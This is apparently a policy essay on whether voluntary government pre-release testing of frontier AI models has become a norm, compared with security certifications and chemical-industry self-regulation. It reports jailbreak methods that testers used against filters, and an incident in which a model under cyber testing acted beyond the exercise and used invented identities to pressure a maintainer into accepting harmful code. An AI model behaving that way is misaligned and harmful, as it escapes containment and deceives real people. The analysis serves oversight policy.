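The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer that tells customers it submits every frontier model to government testers and then secretly skips one. The FTC would need to show that the statement was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them, not that the law required the test. The wording of the promise matters because a claim like "We submit every frontier model before release" can be checked, whereas a promise to engage with governments "as appropriate", as in the 2023 White House commitments, is very hard to break.

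This kind of liability makes it costly to leave a voluntary programme quietly, but it doesn't apply to a company that never joined. It may even discourage companies from joining, as it may with the Cyber Trust Mark. A cautious lawyer might advise a developer to take the government's test but make no promises about it.

### Could skipping a government test count as negligence?

To win a negligence case against an AI developer, an injured party generally has to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and thereby caused the harm. Suppose hackers use a new AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for releasing the model without a government test.

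The hospital would have some good arguments. The developer could not simply answer that testing was voluntary, because no statute required tugs to carry radio receivers either. Five American developers have testing agreements with CAISI, so the hospital could say that they were right and the defendant too slack. Government testers may also have classified knowledge that the developer lacks. The hackers' crime would not automatically clear the developer either, because a company can be liable for foreseeable harm that criminals directly cause, as the court noted in *Wyndham*.

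The developer could reply that a government test is harder to get than a radio receiver, which anyone could buy. A small developer may not know the terms of the American framework, and CAISI may not have the staff to test its model. Receivers were also reasonably reliable, whereas evaluators admit that they can miss dangerous abilities. If the developer had hired a capable private tester, the hospital would need to show that a careful company would have gone to the government as well.

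The cost-benefit reasoning in *Wyndham* helps show how much that last point matters. Suppose an untested model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm, which is an expected harm of $10 million. A government test would prevent 30% of that harm, or $3 million, and delaying the launch would cost the developer $2 million, so skipping the test looks careless. But if private testing has already cut the expected harm to $5 million, the government test would prevent only $1.5 million, so skipping it looks reasonable. Courts would rarely have such precise figures, and the two sides would dispute each one.

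Causation may be the hospital's biggest problem. The master of the Montrose said what he would have done with a warning, but the hospital would have to show that the testers would probably have found the ability the hackers used, and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back. If government testers keep their methods and past results secret, the hospital may struggle to prove even that testing would have found the ability. Evidence that other developers received similar warnings and acted on them would help, but much of that evidence is secret too.

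A court is therefore unlikely to treat skipping a government test as negligence by itself, at least while the tests are hard for outsiders to examine. It could more easily count skipping the test as one piece of evidence against a developer that had done little competent testing of any kind. The hospital's case would be strongest if the developer knew its model was good at hacking and turned down a test that its competitors accepted in order to protect a launch date.

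Liability could also discourage developers from testing. Dranove and Jin describe research suggesting that a drug company might study side effects less if it had to publish everything it found. A developer could reason the same way, since it may have to hand over a bad test report in a lawsuit. If it had released the model without fixing the problem, the report would show that it knew about the danger, which could leave the developer worse off than a competitor that had never taken the test.

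## Did widespread adoption make anyone more secure?

A security standard can spread through an industry without preventing any break-ins. Companies may sign up without doing what the standard requires, or the requirements may not stop attackers. Ideally, researchers would pick companies at random to follow the standard and compare their break-ins with everyone else's, but none of the studies below did that. Most compare companies that chose to join with companies that didn't, and the two groups may have differed from the start. The standard will look more effective than it is if careful companies are keener to join, and less effective if companies trying to hide weak security are keener.

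The studies provide good evidence that some of the required practices work, but much weaker evidence that joining a programme makes a company more secure.

### Card security between inspections

By September 2007, nearly two-thirds of the largest American merchants had shown Visa that they met the payment card standard, PCI DSS. Staying compliant for the rest of the year turned out to be harder. Verizon, the phone company, also carries out PCI DSS assessments, and it tracks how many organisations still meet every requirement at an interim assessment. Verizon's *The state of PCI DSS compliance* explains that this assessment checks how many security controls have remained in place. The figures up to 2017 come from Verizon's *2018 Payment Security Report*, and the last one from *Payment Problems*, a Security Management article on a later edition.

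| Year | Fully compliant at the interim assessment |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 11.1% |
| 2013 | 20.0% |
| 2014 | 37.1% |
| 2015 | 48.4% |
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2017 | 52.5% |
| 2019 | 27.9% |

Compliance rose for four years, then fell over the next three, erasing more than half of the gain. In 2019, eighteen years after Visa's rules first took effect, nearly three-quarters of these organisations fell short of compliance.

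Full compliance is a demanding measure, because an organisation that fails one control counts the same as one that fails half of them. In 2017 the organisations that fell short failed 16.4% of the controls on average, so they still met most of the standard's requirements. The sample is a bigger problem, because Verizon uses only its own assessments and those of firms that share their data, and it says it does not know what share of the world's assessments this covers. Some of the rise and fall in full compliance could come from changes in which companies it counted.

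Verizon also looked at organisations that had suffered a breach and found that none was fully compliant at the time, according to PYMNTS's *Nearly Half Of Global Firms Fail At Payment Security*. This suggests that the standard protects companies that follow it, but chance or hindsight could also explain the result. If 72% of all companies are non-compliant, as in 2019, five breached companies would all be non-compliant by chance about one time in five. Chance would be very unlikely to explain the same result in twenty companies, but hindsight still could, because investigators search harder for a failed control when they know that attackers got in.

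The card companies' council responded to the 2017 figures by saying that its standards protect payment data "when implemented and maintained properly" (PCI Security Standards Council's *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* (2018)). That may be true, but it makes the standard very hard to fault, because the council can attribute any breach to a lapse in compliance. The council's response also doesn't help a customer who wants to know whether a shop is safe today. According to a 2015 Verizon report quoted by Digital Transactions, an assessment proves only that the company could show compliance "at that moment" for the systems the assessor sampled.

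### Trust seals that attracted the wrong websites

In the 2000s many websites displayed a private certifier's seal to reassure visitors about privacy. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined about half a million of the most popular sites to check whether those with a seal were more trustworthy than those without one. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company that ran automated safety tests on websites. SiteAdvisor entered a new email address in each web form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed each site's programs on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

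| Certifier | Untrustworthy sites among those with its seal | Untrustworthy sites among those without it |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 50 of 924 (5.4%) | 13,148 of 528,457 (2.5%) |
| BBBOnLine | 3 of 287 (1.0%) | 13,196 of 529,094 (2.5%) |

A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman found that about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites held TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who saw the seal had reason to be slightly more suspicious. The result held when he allowed for a site's popularity, and when he looked only at sites with web forms or downloads, which have more ways to be judged untrustworthy.

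Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which an offer mostly attracts the people the other side least wants to deal with. A site that plans to spam its visitors gains more from a seal than a famous, honest shop that customers already trust, so it will apply if the seal is easy to get. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and lost a fee whenever it rejected an applicant. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onward and concluded that none required a member to change its practices.

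The problem seems to have grown as TRUSTe added members. None of its 28 members in January 1998 later failed SiteAdvisor's tests, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 did. Edelman had no test results from the earlier years, so he had to assume that the sites hadn't changed since.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both sides could be right, because TRUSTe mainly examined privacy policies while SiteAdvisor tested for spam and harmful software. A site could rewrite its privacy policy and still send hundreds of emails a week. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. His study shows which sites held the seal, but it doesn't show that the seal made any of them worse.

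BBBOnLine did better, probably because it was stricter. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. But only three of its certified sites failed the tests, and the difference between certified and uncertified sites was not statistically significant. Its strictness also kept it small, with only 631 privacy certificates issued when Edelman wrote. It later stopped taking applications.

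### Defence contractors who graded themselves

By 2020 nearly all US defence contracts, except those for off-the-shelf products, required contractors to meet the 110 security requirements in NIST's Special Publication 800-171. But contractors generally judged for themselves whether they met them.

In 2019, the Defense Department's inspector general found that officials were not consistently checking whether contractors met security requirements, and that some contractors lacked required controls, including multi-factor authentication and strong passwords. The auditors examined only a small group of contractors, so their findings don't show how common such failures were across the industry. But all contractors had an incentive to hide gaps, because admitting to one might lose them work and they probably wouldn't get caught.

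The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme. Contractors that hold the least sensitive information still assess themselves. Many that hold more sensitive but unclassified information must pass an assessment by an accredited outside firm every three years, and government assessors check companies on the most sensitive programmes. The department began adding these requirements to contracts in November 2025 and scheduled wider use of outside assessments for a year later.

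It is too early to tell whether certified contractors suffer fewer break-ins. In the meantime, it would be useful to compare the scores contractors gave themselves with the scores outside assessors give them. If the assessors' scores are much lower, that would show how far contractors had overstated their compliance.

### Cyber Essentials and the insurance claims

The British government commissioned Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) to assess its cybersecurity certification scheme. The evaluation surveyed 606 organisations that held the certificate or used to, and 516 that never had. It relied mostly on their opinions and did not count break-ins, because break-ins are rare and organisations are reluctant to report them.

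Among certified organisations, 82% were confident that the scheme's controls had improved their protection against common threats. But when the researchers asked how far they would have put the controls in place without the scheme, the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. Taken literally, those answers mean the scheme changed very little.

The evaluators suspected that organisations were overestimating their own security, and some of the interviews support this. One large company said that Cyber Essentials had alerted it to 500 or 600 machines nearing the end of their working lives, which nobody would otherwise have been watching. Organisations' opinions of their own security are also a poor guide, because those that had never held the certificate were about as confident as those that had.

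The survey also recruited the two groups differently. Certified organisations mostly received a link from the bodies that had certified them, and the response rate is unknown. For the comparison group, interviewers phoned 8,845 organisations, of which 491 took part. The researchers adjusted the results for size and location but did not otherwise match the groups.

There is better evidence for the controls themselves. Pye Tait cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, which found that the controls dealt with 99% of 200 weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet. In a 2019 study of 20 small and medium-sized companies, the controls fully dealt with 69% of the weaknesses and partly dealt with another 29%. These studies suggest that an organisation is safer if it applies the controls, but they don't show that a certificate gets organisations to apply them.

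The government relies most heavily on insurance data. In an early comparison using 2022 data, certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The government later raised the figure to 92%, and a minister said in 2024 that "we can now prove" the scheme improves security (UK government).

The figures don't prove that certification made organisations more secure, because a certificate that did nothing could produce almost the same result. Suppose that 1% of careful organisations make a claim each year, compared with 10% of careless ones. If nine in ten certified organisations are careful, 1.9% of them will claim. If only one in ten uncertified organisations is careful, 9.1% of them will claim. Certified organisations would then make 79% fewer claims, even if the certificate had no effect.

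Comparing customers with the same policy removes some differences between the groups, but not this one. How organisations get their insurance could also affect the number of claims. Smaller certified organisations can get £25,000 of cover at no extra cost. If the comparison includes them, some may make fewer claims because they already have a larger policy elsewhere or forgot they had this cover.

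The wealth manager St. James's Place asked more than 2,800 partner firms to get Cyber Essentials Plus. This is closer to a fair test because many of these firms would presumably not have applied on their own, which reduces the problem of self-selection. The NCSC reports that security incidents fell by around 80%. But this is a before-and-after figure with no comparison group, and the firms may have improved their security in other ways at the same time.

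Critics of the scheme can't prove much from national figures either. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* noted that attacks were at record highs when the government declared success. But fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate, so even if certification were very effective, it would hardly have affected the national total.

### Responsible Care: members against non-members

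The best long-run comparisons come from outside security. American chemical companies created Responsible Care in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The main trade association required its members to adopt the programme. It had more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and reported on its own progress. When King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

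The researchers followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions data that American plants must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type. Companies in the programme polluted more than expected in 1990 and improved more slowly than non-members in the following years.

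The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could have pointed to a large reduction and credited the programme. Only a comparison with non-members could have shown that this was misleading.

King and Lenox suggest that membership worked like insurance, because outsiders couldn't easily tell members apart and a heavy polluter could join, benefit from the programme's good name and face less pressure to clean up. But when they controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. They also acknowledge that members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully. Their study is therefore stronger evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that it caused harm.

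Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in an early draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, doubted even the weaker conclusion. Few plants changed their membership status during the study, so King and Lenox's second method had few cases to draw on, and their production data were unreliable. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. If regulators press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, the whole company has more reason to join, but the pressure shouldn't directly change emissions at its Louisiana plant. Emissions in Louisiana can then help to show the effect of membership.

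*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) applied this approach to 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. An earlier draft, which used fewer plants, found rises of 7–9% in pollution relative to plant size, and only in some versions of the analysis. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but neither the draft nor the published paper found that membership reduced pollution on average.

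The same researchers got a much better result for safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Using a second method, which compared members with non-members that looked similar, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

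The difference may be because an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Companies would have wanted to prevent accidents anyway, so they may have welcomed advice on how to do it. Membership was also good publicity. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one company's accident did less damage to other chemical companies after the industry began regulating itself. Companies could therefore gain from the programme without polluting less.

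### Can a weak standard become a strong one?

Defenders of weak standards can reasonably reply that a demanding programme may attract only a few companies, as BBBOnLine's did, whereas an easy one can sign up the whole industry and become stricter later. By then, companies would already have the staff and procedures to meet tougher rules, and leaving would attract attention.

By 2002 only 25% of Responsible Care's requirements went beyond the law, down from 87% in 1988, and progress had levelled off in some areas, according to Quality Digest. The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification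 on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically significant effect on accidents across 1,136 plants.

These results suggest that adding an inspector is not enough, though they don't rule out a small benefit, especially for accidents, which are rare. Responsible Care's codes required companies to have certain procedures but didn't set targets for reductions, so an inspector could confirm that a company had a plan for reducing waste without confirming that it produced less waste.

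Tightening standards has worked elsewhere. Browser makers shortened the life of website certificates even after most issuers had voted against the change. King and Lenox point to the American nuclear industry, where power companies also inspect one another through an industry body. An earlier study by Joseph Rees credited that body with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The industry body could report a bad plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

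In both examples, someone could check what companies did and heavily penalize those that fell short. Signing up the whole industry doesn't create that power, and may make it harder to use, because members that expect to fail a stricter standard can vote against it. Without that power, a norm is most likely to change what companies do when they benefit directly from the change, as they do from having fewer explosions. When the benefit goes mainly to other people, companies have more reason to do only the paperwork.

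## Is government testing now expected before a model is released?

British officials now expect the largest American developers to submit their leading models to UK AISI before release, and some object when one doesn't. In the United States, five developers have agreed to similar tests, but the government publishes so little that outsiders can rarely tell which models it has tested. Companies outside this group can release a model without a government test and face no visible consequences.

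### Fourteen releases

The best-documented tests are from 2024. UK AISI tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released the model that June and shared the results with its American counterpart. In November and December, the two institutes published joint reports on tests they had run before the release of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Anthropic and OpenAI described the next round of testing in posts published on the same day in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both institutes tried to break the filters protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before the models were released. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the British institute began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in May, before OpenAI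 released either product.

Most of the evidence for 2026 comes from journalists. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release but had not received Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. This implies that the institute tested Mythos 5 before its release.

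On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that UK AISI would not get to test these models either. In an unusual launch in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*.

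In the table, "unknown" means that the disclosures in the last column don't settle the question.

| Release | Developer | CAISI tested it first? | UK AISI tested it first? | Where disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Anthropic | Received the British results | Yes | Model card |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet upgrade, October 2024 | Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Institutes' joint report |
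| o1, December 2024 | OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Institutes' joint report |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Google | Unknown | Tested, but timing unknown | Company statement |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, May and August 2025 | Anthropic | Yes, safeguards | Yes, safeguards | Anthropic |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | xAI | Unknown | Unknown | – |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, July and August 2025 | OpenAI | Tested Agent, but timing unknown | Yes, safeguards | OpenAI |
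| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Unknown | Yes; no public release | UK AISI's findings |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic | Unknown | Yes, by implication | Kelly |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | Gold |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic | Unknown | No | Jones |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Unknown | Tested in release week | Jones |
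| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Anthropic | Unknown | Reportedly not | Kelly |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September 2026 | OpenAI | Unknown | Reportedly not | Kelly |

UK AISI appears to have tested seven of the fourteen entries before release and missed three, all in September 2026. It is unclear whether it tested the other four. These figures don't measure its coverage of the industry, because the list favours releases that somebody wrote about.

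The American column has no confirmed test for 2026, even though CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. The gap is probably due more to secrecy than to a lack of testing. A senior official told Politico that having the United States review models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). If that is right, some American agency tested most of the 2026 models, but the public can't tell which agency or what it found.

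Developers don't always name external testers in their own documents. Anthropic credits METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and that model's public version, Fable 5.1. Three weeks later, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 mentioned external testing without naming the tester.

### Companies that held back

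UK AISI had trouble getting access to models at first. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the developers that had promised access were not yet providing it. By the end of that year, UK AISI had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and by July 2026 Google DeepMind was supplying models too.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that UK AISI was among the model's testers. In its reply, Google did not say whether the institute had tested the model before launch.

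xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no model card at all, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. An adviser to xAI answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a card in August.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026. xAI is the best example of a reluctant company joining, because ten months earlier it had launched a model without publishing its own test results. But Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* noted that the agreements followed reports that the White House was considering an order on testing before release. The companies may have signed because they expected a rule, rather than to match their competitors. Outsiders also can't tell whether xAI has submitted a Grok model since.

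Meta and Amazon had no agreement with CAISI in May. Meta was developing open models in August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), and the White House framework exempts such models. Meta can therefore keep those models outside the framework without refusing to take part.

Chinese developers don't submit models to CAISI, but it tests some of them. Nextgov/FCW reported that CAISI had examined DeepSeek and found it weaker in accuracy, security and cost efficiency. CAISI can use such a test to warn buyers, but the test happens after release and doesn't require DeepSeek's cooperation. Some smaller American laboratories might volunteer for testing if they knew the terms.

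So the only reluctant companies to have joined are leading American developers of closed models. The practice passes this test reasonably well within that group but fails it across the whole industry.

### What skipping a test costs

When the parliamentarians complained about Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google said it had kept its promises, rather than arguing that testing was voluntary. This response is a sign of a norm, like the American explanations for keeping land mines in Korea.

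A more direct example is Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, 2026 without giving the UK access for pre-release testing. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the decision caused concern inside the British government and UK AISI. In public, the Cabinet Office said only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Britain announced no penalty, and would have had difficulty imposing one. Anthropic said the model was available only to some American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to expand access.

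Anthropic did allow some outside testing. METR (2026) assessed the model's ability to do AI research, under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a small number of its own tests over ten business days. This was useful, but it did not replace a government test of whether the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

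UK AISI could still have used Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model and was on general release, but its safeguards block some of the biology and hacking work that government testers most want to measure. Ticong also points out that a test after launch comes too late to change the safeguards customers first receive.

The consequences for Anthropic therefore seem to have been some critical press coverage and a few awkward weeks with British officials. It is hard to say how much a company would have suffered if it had refused on its own, because the US government was involved in this decision.

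Meta is a better comparison in the United States. It had no testing agreement in May, yet the White House invited it to the August briefing on the framework, and Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the September accord. Staying out of CAISI's programme does not seem to have hurt Meta's standing with the administration. Private penalties are possible, but the public evidence shows only mild damage to reputation in Britain and almost none in America, so the practice comes close to failing this test.

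### The White House request

Later in September, a Politico report described by Stan helped explain the British institute's exclusion. According to the report, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the United States shared the models with partners. The official also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies".

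This explanation doesn't easily fit a case Ticong had already noticed. UK AISI got to test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had restricted the model to selected American organisations after a US government review. Either the policy was newer than the official implied, or the administration had applied it less strictly before.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that UK AISI would keep its early access. He had lobbied for the change, according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). Narayan was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but when Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country relying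 on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

British testing recovered within three weeks of the request becoming public, which suggests it is somewhat durable. But it recovered because two governments negotiated. None of the accounts describes customers or rival developers pressing Anthropic to resume sending its models to UK AISI, as might have happened if testing had become an industry norm. British access turned out to depend on the US government as well as on the companies.

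Government testing has otherwise lasted well and has, for now, partly withstood changes of government. UK AISI has outlived the government that created it and still tests models under Prime Minister Andy Burnham, and the American agreements also survived a change of president. But no public account describes a company delaying a valuable launch for a test while a competitor skipped testing, so nobody can yet say how well the practice would hold up if commercial incentives changed.

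### Scoring the promises of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on whether they kept their early promises. It covered the fifteen companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023, plus Apple, which signed in July 2024.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company carries out external red-teaming. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two of them independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

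| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

Companies scored 53% on average. Their lowest average score, 17%, was for protecting model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model. They scored highest on marking AI-generated images and sound, but many got full marks there only because they made no products that generate them.

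Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their 2024 testing agreements. By the same rule, Google and Microsoft would now earn it too. These four companies also scored highest in the study. The companies that sign testing agreements are apparently the ones that already disclosed the most, so signing may be more a sign that a company was already careful than a way of making it careful.

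That point shows a weakness in the scoring, because an agreement that allows testing is not evidence that a test took place. The scores may also be too low for companies that keep their promises without publicizing it. A company that protects its model weights well has a good reason not to publish the details, but Wang and colleagues had to give it a zero. Some scores were too high, because they gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that worked against it.

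Differences in the commitments' wording made scoring harder. The version companies signed in September 2023 covers models more powerful than the company's own best model, while the July version refers to the industry frontier. A company that trailed its rivals could therefore have had to test a new model under the September version but not under the July one. Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments had changed companies' behaviour, because nobody knows what they would have done without signing.

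### Fixes that followed testing

Some tests have led developers to change their products. CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI also demonstrated an attack that got past the protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of the filters that block dangerous requests, and the testers found a range of ways through them:

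- A false note claiming that a person had already reviewed the material could get it past the filter entirely. Anthropic patched this.
- Requests written in a cipher or with substituted characters could hide their meaning. Anthropic changed its detection systems to recognise them.
- One "universal jailbreak", a method that works for many different harmful requests, disguised the conversation so well that Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards rather than blocking that one trick.

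The testers had unusually good access. They could attack an unprotected model first, then better-protected versions, and see the scores the filters gave each attempt. At critical times they were in touch with Anthropic every day. A company that only wanted to pass a test would have little reason to help the testers this much.

Both governments have endorsed these accounts. NIST credits the improvements to CAISI's research and evaluations, and UK AISI also directs readers to the companies' posts. These endorsements provide only limited confirmation because both rely on what the companies wrote about themselves. Companies choose which findings to describe, and they are more likely to describe the ones they fixed. Anthropic also says the testers found some weaknesses only after deployment, so some fixes were not in place at launch.

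A later British test exposed a problem with the testing as well as the model. UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to find a hidden flag in a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Ticong reports that in one case an agent used invented identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real-world harm.

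Afterwards, UK AISI stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests, and Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. In Anthropic's later simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The British finding may have contributed to the improvement, but Anthropic was also investigating other incidents at the time, and it cautions that the simulations do not predict how the model will behave in practice.

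### Launches that slowed down

Examples of a government test delaying a launch are much harder to find. The closest case is GPT-5.6, which a source told Gold that OpenAI and the administration considered "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI agreed to a limited release and had been working with the administration on it for some time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

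The request shows that the government's view of a model's abilities can affect how many people get it, but not that a test found a problem OpenAI then had to fix. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that, according to OpenAI executives, the White House's voluntary testing process did not exist yet. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes an administration official who insisted that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

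Jones reports that the Commerce Department was concerned that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the administration banned the models' export. Anthropic temporarily withdrew them. If a government tester had found the weakness, this would be the strongest known example of testing affecting a release. However, it would be a case of the government using its legal powers after launch, rather than a company acting on advice before launch.

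On the fourth test, companies have fixed some of the problems testers found, and OpenAI did so quickly in one case. Public evidence doesn't show how often companies ignore a finding, or whether they have submitted every model they should. More evidence seems unlikely soon. In early November 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to give the non-profit Protect Democracy Project key documents about the framework, despite an agreement they reached in September after a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A developer could have postponed a launch because of an American test, or gone ahead despite one, without the public finding out.

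## How voluntary is the testing, and how much of it has become law?

No law in Britain or the United States requires developers to give models to government testers before release. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order calling such testing voluntary. But that same month, his administration used export law in a way that took two Anthropic models off the market, and it got OpenAI to limit a launch. In August, Gao (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that the government had forced both companies to act. That is accurate for Anthropic, which received a legal order. OpenAI agreed to a request, though two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

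### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. The order applied even to foreign nationals living in the United States or working for Anthropic. It threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

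The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order, argued that recalling models over such narrow findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

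The government's account is much shorter. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, but it described its tests, while the Commerce Department did not publish the order or its reasons.

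The department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30. By then the company had trained a new filter that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. In return for lifting the controls, Lutnick got Anthropic to agree to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models, according to a letter seen by Reuters (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its promises or circumstances change.

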